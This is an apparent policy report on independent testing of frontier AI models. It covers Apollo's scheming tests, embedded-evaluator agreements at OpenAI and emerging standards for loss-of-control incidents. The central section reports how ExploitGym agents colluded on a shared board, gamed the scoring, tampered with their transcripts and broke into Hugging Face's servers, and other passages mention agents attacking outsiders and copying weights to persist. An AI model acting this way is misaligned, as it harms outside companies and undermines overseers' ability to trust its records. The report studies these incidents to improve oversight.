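Governments have an advantage when a test depends on secret information, while a specialist organisation can spend years on a single problem. Apollo Research, for example, has concentrated on scheming. Its *Scheming research* lists the tests Apollo ran on Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026, which covered sabotage, sandbagging and attempts by the model to copy its own weights out of the developer's control. In July Apollo reported finding no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

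That finding is relative, so it could be correct even if all the models were risky. Apollo's page dates it to 9 July, two days before agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows that a test of one model on its own can leave out a lot, but it does not show that Apollo was wrong, because OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking and the agents were working in a large group.

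Outsiders can see how a model came to behave as it does only if the developer lets them. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, and that outsiders should also examine training. They could look at versions saved during training, the tasks the model practised on, the behaviour that was rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a model lied often halfway through training and then stopped. Training records might show whether it had become honest or had only learned which lies the developer's tests could catch, but a tester who saw only the final version would have little chance of telling.

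### METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

METR got an unusually close look inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In early July, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of these were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

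*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under a contract with METR. They had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six in all, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their evidence.

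OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI provided several times.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a store of software packages. The benchmark's developers estimate that agents cannot break into 30–40% of the target programs through the specified weakness. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the package store. On 8 July one of them used the store to set up a message board, and about 1,200 agents eventually took part.

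Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scoring system would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully straight away. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to replace the target programs, alter their own records or interfere with the scoring. One agent became a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

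The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, grew out of this work. The agents were looking for records there that would show how the scoring system worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, the agents were running their own code on the company's servers.

This is 58% of the agents that ever used the board, but some of those had presumably stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents on the board around that time, more than 90% quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

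The investigation also found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% succeeded in small tests, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and did not mention fooling people. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so more thorough tampering could have misled them too.

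### What METR could not check

Wijk and colleagues tested how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. With a sample of this size, even if they had traced all 100 messages, agents whose transcripts they lacked could have written about 1,900 (3%) of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages.

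More seriously, three people could not read so much material in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so they may have made the attackers look better than they were.

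The reading agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice them lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. The researchers checked some of the work by hand, and the main figures come from large sets of records. Their account of what happened is therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' reasoning, which depends more on examples the AI selected.

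OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used other unauthorised message boards in training since May and broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreed scope also excluded assessing OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another attack. The researchers could not test whether the internal model would have done something worse, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

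METR had set out a more ambitious plan in late July. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months and should establish whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The August report therefore describes in detail what the agents did but leaves open why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

OpenAI could redact anything from the report that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The researchers could say where they believed OpenAI had redacted something important. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. Readers cannot tell which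 passages this changed.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer and found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Breaches during contractors' tests

OpenAI staff ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but agents have also attacked outsiders during tests run by contractors. During evaluations in 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems. Several of these evaluations involved the contractor Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs).

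On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test. One partner was very probably AISI, which published its report on the July incident the same day. OpenAI blamed the incidents on the configuration of the tests and the models' growing abilities.

In AISI's test, it was fairly clear who was responsible because AISI had set up the test itself and acknowledged its mistakes. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had supplied the model, switched off the filters and built the environment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general had called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

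Responsibility is easier to lose track of when a developer hires a contractor. The developer may decide which filters to remove while the contractor builds the simulated network, and each may assume that the other is watching the agents. Their contract could specify who controls internet access, who can stop a run and who must warn outsiders, but it would not bind the companies an agent might attack or give them any rights. An attacked company would still need to find out whose agent it was, and the developer and the contractor both have commercial reasons to say as little as possible.

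### The promise of employee-like access

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with continuing access to its systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published seven principles for such work. One was that the developer should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

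On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, Transluce and Goodfire, were new to this kind of work at OpenAI. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
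| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its priorities within an agreed scope; a second test, of monitoring, still depends on agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

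The programme gives outsiders some of the evidence that Apollo had said tests of finished models lacked. METR will be able to run versions of a model saved during training and read the records of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will see internal tests that OpenAI has not published, along with their results, and can judge whether the tests would catch a deceptive model. Reviewing OpenAI's tests could be more useful than adding another outside test of deception, because OpenAI uses its own tests far more often than any outsider could.

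However, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. OpenAI must also approve each team member, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx considered such conversations important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

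An employee with a serious complaint may be unwilling to talk on these terms. The blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thought they could make other employees more cautious. The three researchers criticised the new arrangement, saying it made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

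OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to people who were not on the list. Developers have some reason to be careful, since an evaluator who visits several companies could carry one company's secrets to another. This risk justifies screening evaluators and limiting what they may take away, but it is a weaker reason for controlling which employees can raise a concern.

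Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that no investigation is truly independent if its subject has the final say over much of what investigators examine. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Thezvi was more favourable. He praised the choice of evaluators and the value of their projects, but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He noted that none of the four would check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main task.

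### What embedded evaluators may publish

Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI will see the report first and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if removals meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will list the access requests that OpenAI approved or refused. If the two organizations disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

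Apollo has similar rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Before publishing something it learned from an employee, Apollo must either confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

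Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that Wijk and colleagues did not face. Had this rule applied to the Hugging Face investigation, it would have covered the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and the public might have learned little from METR about the attack. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI's board committee would still learn of such findings, but governments and other companies might not.

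### Four questions about independence

Answers to four practical questions give a fair idea of how independent an evaluator is. Terms vary by project, so the table uses METR's Hugging Face investigation and Transluce's pilot as examples.

| | AISI | METR at OpenAI | A hired contractor | Transluce, embedded at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The British government | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | The client | Transluce, with computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI |
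| Who chooses? | AISI chooses its tests; the developer decides whether to supply an unreleased model | OpenAI invited METR, and they agreed the scope | The client | OpenAI agreed to the evaluator and must approve its staff |
| Who controls publication? | AISI, which withholds secret and commercially sensitive details | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The contract, usually in the client's favour | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
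| Who can end access? | The developer | OpenAI | The client | OpenAI controls further access; the pilot ends after six weeks |

Payment is the most familiar source of bias, since a contractor that depends on a few AI companies for its income has a reason not to upset them. But refusing payment does not remove the problem. METR took no fee from OpenAI and admitted that it still worried about losing future opportunities to investigate. AISI has a secure income but faces much the same difficulty, because a developer can stop giving it unreleased models.

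An evaluator's other business can also create a conflict of interest. Apollo began as a non-profit project but announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It now offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so a developer whose models it tests could also be its customer. thezvi cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He thought Goodfire's project looked much like contract work for OpenAI. This matters less if Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers fix problems, but such an arrangement would be a poor basis for assuring the public that OpenAI's models are safe.

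Control over publication has varied even within METR's work for OpenAI. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the Hugging Face report in August, but METR could indicate where important material was missing. When METR and Redwood described the test of OpenAI's monitoring in October, they could publish only a broad summary and had no independent right to reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

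The right to describe redactions is important because readers may otherwise mistake missing evidence for a clean result. If a report includes a note that OpenAI removed evidence about one model's training, a regulator or journalist knows what to ask about.

### Towards required audits

In all four columns of the table, the developer or client decides how long access lasts. Legislation could change this. Signatories to the European Code of Practice are already expected to use outside evaluators in most cases, and lawmakers in some American states want to require audits or regulate auditors.

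SB 315 in Illinois is one move towards compulsory audits. Two Californian bills, as introduced in 2025, took different approaches. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models and giving developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state.

Requiring audits would stop developers from skipping them, but it would not make the auditor independent if the developer could still choose among several firms and pay the one it preferred. Audits of company accounts have long had this weakness, which is one reason many countries regulate auditors as well as requiring audits. A registration scheme such as AB 1405's could help by letting the state discipline auditors who cover up problems. Legal protection for certified models, as in SB 813, would give developers a strong reason both to take part and to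 look for a lenient certifier.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Thezvi found this plausible, but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the stronger promise Altman made two weeks before the accord. The four pilots do not fulfil that promise.

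## Standards bodies and joint testing between institutes

OpenAI defended the limits on its embedded evaluators partly by saying that no standards for such work existed yet. Standards for the tests themselves are only slightly more developed.

A standard is an agreed document that defines terms, describes a method or sets requirements. If one institute reports that a model replicated in 20% of runs and another reports 60% for the same model, the second may have counted the best of several attempts, or given its agent the password to the target machine. A standard could fix what counts as replication and how to run the test, and require every report to include the number of attempts, the agent's tools and whether its filters were on. Laws and contracts can also cite a standard, so a hospital buying an AI agent could require the seller to test it by a named method without describing that method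 in the contract.

Evaluators still disagree about basic terms. The Fudan and British results on replication seemed to conflict largely because the two teams defined replication differently. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that there is no consensus on what red-teaming means for AI. The word "standards" also causes confusion, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), because people who call for standards often don't make clear which type they want.

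Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. The article is weak evidence, since it quotes neither company and gives the wrong founding year for AISI. The complaint is still plausible, because a developer whose model gets different results from two governments has to work out whether the model or the method explains the difference.

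### Why replication and deception lag behind

Formal standards bodies work by consensus, and an international standard commonly takes about three years. A committee that began work on replication when the British institute opened in November 2023 might have finished in November 2026. It would have started from METR's 12 tasks, because RepliBench did not yet exist. By the time it finished, agents were breaking into simulated networks that no 2023 model could have attacked. Tests for deception have changed just as fast. Less than six months after sharing its first sabotage results, AISI added a test of whether a model continues sabotage that has already begun.

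*AI Standards for Global Impact*, from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, notes that developers now update models weekly, so an annual certificate quickly goes out of date. It adds that laboratories' protocols for deeper safety tests are rarely compatible.

Publishing a test in enough detail for others to repeat it can also spoil it. If the text ends up in a model's training data, the model may do better on the test without having become more capable. This would make the model look more dangerous than it is in a replication test, but it is likely to make it look safer than it is in a deception test, because a model that has read about a scenario can recognise it and behave well.

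One compromise is to publish the method and keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST started a testbed that measures models on sequestered data, which is kept apart for testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Canada's safety institute favours something similar for reports. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by its parent department, ISED, argues for telling readers as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material, such as weapons questions and working jailbreaks.

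### What NIST has issued

NIST's best-known document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary and groups risk management under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation can use it to decide who is responsible for a risk and how to track it, but it contains no test for replication or deception.

The AI 800 series deals more directly with advanced models. NIST issued AI 800-1 as a draft in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It covers deliberate misuse by people, so it largely leaves out what a model might do unprompted. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. It was still an initial public draft when the international network of institutes cited it in July 2026.

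In early 2026 the American institute, then called CAISI, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It aims to encourage industry-led standards that let agents work together securely, including ways to establish an agent's identity. Reliable identification would help cloud providers notice an agent renting computers under a false name, one of the steps towards replication that RepliBench tests.

NIST addressed loss of control much more directly on 16 October 2026, when it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies defined a new term, the "SI control incident", in which "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's word for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the term covers cases in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed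 and that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

An AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as it may be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. The agents that attacked strangers during AISI's test in July 2026 would fit the definition well, since AISI had asked them only to break into a simulated network.

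The word "uninstructed" excludes some cases that matter for replication. The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed even when the agent is obeying instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. Palisade's experiment would not count either, because the researchers told the agents to copy models onto other computers. Nor would a criminal's deliberate release of a self-copying agent. The definition helps record what models do by themselves, but a count of control incidents would be little help in judging how well models could replicate for someone who wanted them to.

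The definition covers only some kinds of deception. An agent that altered its records to mislead its overseers would be undermining human oversight, but one that falsely told a customer it was human might not be, unless its operator had forbidden it to do so.

The practices are mostly about containment. Organisations should give agents as little access as possible, limit them to an approved list of network destinations, and be able to stop them quickly. They should also expect agents to find misconfigurations. The agencies single out copying model weights and running a model unmonitored as ways an agent could persist after its operators thought they had stopped it. An approved list would have blocked many of the agents' actions in AISI's test, but perhaps not the worst attack. That attack took place on GitHub, which testers might well approve because agents can download tools there.

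ExecutiveGov reports that members of Task Group 8, part of the consortium that NIST set up in 2024, gave feedback on the document. The group works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. The agencies have left open the possibility of later guidance on training and evaluating agents.

### International, European and British standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, develop AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. It requires the organisation to assess risks, assign responsibilities, check its results and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does so, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors.

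This certificate covers a company's procedures, not its models. A developer could meet every requirement and still release a model that sabotaged research in a situation nobody had thought to test. The certificate does give some assurance that somebody at the company is responsible for investigating such a problem. SC 42 has also worked on ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI that adapts methods from software testing.

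Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write standards for the EU's AI Act through their joint committee, JTC 21. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted one and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Many companies therefore treat such standards as nearly compulsory. The committee missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. The standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves in place of standards for now.

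| Body | Main documents | Do they bind? | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Risk Management Framework; drafts AI 800-1 and 800-2; incident practices of October 2026 | No | The incident practices address it directly |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 on management; 42119 series on testing | No, but contracts can require certification | No dedicated test for replication or deception |
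| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Standards supporting the AI Act | No, but accepted standards help to show legal compliance | Mainly concerned with high-risk uses |
| ETSI | EN 304 223 on the security of AI systems | No, unless a law or contract cites it | Protects AI from attackers, including theft of models |
| BSI | British editions of international standards | No, unless a law or contract cites them | No dedicated test for replication or deception |

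ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, turned a British government code on AI cybersecurity into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard. Government guidance can therefore become a formal standard fairly quickly when its subject is well understood. Better protection for model weights would also make it harder for a person to steal them or for a model to copy its own.

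BSI represents Britain in the international and European standards committees. The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, keeps a database of standards, trains people to use them, and helps organisations take part in the committees, but it does not write standards.

### Rules written by evaluators and developers

Evaluators have started to write their own rules. METR has published an example protocol for testing agents. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. OpenAI's four pilots differ most in these three areas, but evaluators cannot force a developer to accept the standard's terms.

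Developers also have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests for some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour, as well as for weapons and cyber abilities. The forum calls it a snapshot of current practice. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the forum acknowledged that the science of measuring AI safety is still relatively immature. These documents can help a new evaluator, but developers have a reason to present their existing methods as best practice.

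Developers also publish policies on when a model would need stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies and found that the abilities they set thresholds for include autonomous replication. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. A shared standard would let outsiders compare them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) argued that proposals for managing frontier risks draw on both company policies and older risk-management standards but often don't explain how the two relate.

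### The joint agent test of July 2025

The international network of institutes has tried to develop common methods by testing together. In an early exercise, its members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, and compared automated grading with human grading. In July 2025 the network reported on its third joint exercise, which tested agents.

Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part in the joint tests. Singapore's institute led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and AISI led the other part, on cybersecurity. The institutes tested both open and closed models on tasks from existing public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and did not intend to rank the models.

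Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots. Two institutes can run the same chatbot test by sharing the questions and marking scheme, but for an agent they also have to agree on the tools, the number of steps allowed and the simulated environment it acts in. Translation adds another source of error. If an institute translates the instructions of a fraud task but the simulated bank still replies in English, the agent may fail because of the mixture of languages, and the institute could mistake the failure for caution.

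Testers also have to read the record of an agent's actions, because an agent that does not leak a customer's address may have failed to open the file. The network later listed agent reliability, scaffolding and sandbox setup among the other problems in testing agents.

The three subjects did not include replication or a model deceiving its operators. Fraud involves deception, but an agent that helps someone commit fraud on request is not pursuing a goal against its operator's wishes. The exercise was still relevant because a common replication test would also require agreement on tools, steps and sandboxes.

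### From joint tests to written guidance

In February 2026 the network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report uncertainty, and consider different languages because safeguards may work differently in each. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be or how much information evaluators should share.

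The network's first full guidance document followed in July, at a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it mainly covers how to make results comparable. For instance, evaluators should always grade answers the same way, but they may prompt models differently if the aim is to find out the most each can do.

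Testers can overstate a model's ability by choosing the prompt that scores best and reporting that score, which the network describes as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of a certain kind, and a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions. Even if the prompts make no difference, scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If luck affects each run separately, the best of the 20 scores will average about 63%, which is 13 points above the model's true ability.

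The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 100 questions, a tester might use 3 for first experiments, 72 for choosing prompts and settings, and the last 25 only for the reported result. This works less well for replication tests because RepliBench may have as few as 50 tasks, so a final set of 20% might contain only 10, and because tasks from the same family resemble one another.

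The guidance also tells evaluators to look for cheating and to report any signs that a model recognised the test. The network's warning that a model's failure to mention a test does not show it was unaware of it may be the most useful part of the document for deception tests.

But the guidance does not otherwise cover deception or replication. It expressly excludes agentic tests (which include replication tests), propensity tests, red-teaming and the interpretation of results. The network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it began with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. That order is sensible for building up a profession, but it leaves the tests most relevant to loss of control until later. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will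 pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

Members have also written separately about the open questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests should reflect where a product will operate and how people use it. France's institute advised evaluators with little money or time to start with the decision a test is meant to inform and ask which results would change it.

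### How AISI spreads its methods

AISI also influences other testers through software. It released Inspect in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made tests that November, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Inspect sends tasks to a model, gives it tools, records what it does and helps grade the answers. In August 2025 AISI added a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes, and it has since released tools for reading long records and for deciding when a test has run long enough.

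Institutes that use Inspect can run the same test code and exchange records in the same format, which gives them part of what a formal standard would provide. The network recommends such software, including Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, because it reduces programming errors and makes results easier to repeat. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools.

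In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook that describes the rest of its testing system in five layers and links to the code where it is public. New organisations can copy individual parts or use the whole as a model for "building their own AISI". This particularly helps small institutes like Japan's, which could not easily develop such a system alone.

Using the same software does not guarantee comparable results. Two testers can run the same task in Inspect with different numbers of attempts and different filters. A fault in a tool that everyone uses could also affect everyone's results, so agreement between institutes would be less reassuring than it looked.

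AISI's October 2026 advice to developers is the closest it has come to writing standards for their conduct. It followed Burnham's commitment at the United Nations on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. The advice is not binding, so AISI can revise it as soon as it learns something new, but developers can also ignore it.

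On 2 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a primer on monitorability, which it defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. For example, if models stopped writing out their reasoning in readable form, a standard that relied on reading it would lose much of its value.

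### The proposed standards for the G20

Two days before the primer, 10 Downing Street gave AISI a more formal task. Before the December G20 meeting in Miami, the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion. There was no sign of them by 4 December. On 3 December, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still speaking of technical standards that Britain would develop with India and other countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

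Burnham hopes to build on the proposals during Britain's G20 presidency and conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that he wants world leaders to ratify it at the Manchester summit in November 2027. This leaves about a year to agree on a text. Formal standards usually take longer than that, and AISI has seen models' cyber skills improve in less time.

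Britain may struggle to persuade the G20. The United States, which hosts the Miami meeting, has asked members not to create new institutions for governing AI, as The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported in September. That month all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles". Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes these as non-binding guidelines that favour separate rules for each sector and discourage new AI regulators. Leaders were due to adopt them formally in Miami.

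A testing standard is compatible with these principles, because existing institutes could use it without any new regulator. The principles also call for governments and companies to vet new technologies together. Burnham's demand that independent experts be able to check how developers manage risks is harder to meet, because in America the experts' access still depends on the developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Most of the leading developers are based in those two countries, so an agreement without them would leave out most of the important models.

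Britain has also looked for smaller agreements. On 13 October it renewed a partnership with Canada. The text, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), promises work on AI security standards that each country can recognise. On 9 November governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a French appeal for independent evaluations that cover loss of control. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

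These texts don't contain instructions for testers, and neither do the ten principles that King Charles III and technology companies presented on 4 December, which include the demand that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Anyone writing a standard for honesty would have to decide, for example, whether a model fails if it avoids saying it is an AI, and how often it may do so. AISI made such a decision when it counted only clear admissions in RealityTest.

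### Who should write the standards

An institute can write guidance much faster than a formal committee. AISI changed its own controls and advised others on theirs within three months of the July incident. The American agencies published their incident practices the same month. Speed matters because a developer that waited for an international standard on containing agents would train several generations of models before the standard was ready.

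Formal standards have a better claim than the institutes' guidance to represent everyone affected. National bodies vote on ISO standards after a comment period, while AISI's guidance comes from one government and mostly reflects the views of the institute's own researchers. The network's guidance is somewhere in between because ten members developed it, but all of them except Kenya are wealthy countries or blocs, and China is not among them.

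Industry has influence over both standards bodies and the institutes. Companies can pay experts to sit on committees for years, which universities and charities often cannot afford. AISI has no such committees, but it needs developers to keep giving it models. At a G7 meeting in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body that would work with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* called the proposal obviously self-serving but recommended that governments accept it, provided they could enforce the results. Companies know more than anyone else about how their models work, so a body without them would probably write poor standards. Enforcement would matter most when complying with a standard would hurt their business.

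The work could reasonably be divided by how quickly each part changes. Definitions, minimum contents for reports and rules on evaluators' independence should last for years, so a formal committee can settle them. Institutes could keep the tasks and methods up to date. A law could then require developers to have their models tested by the current method without specifying what that method is. Whoever updated the method would have a good deal of power, and governments would have to decide how much say developers should have.

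Standards bodies could adopt a reporting standard for replication and deception tests before there is agreement on the best test. The standard could require evaluators to state how many attempts the model had, which safeguards were off, whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, and what the developer removed from the report. Such reporting is feasible, since AISI and METR have published most of these details in at least some of their reports.
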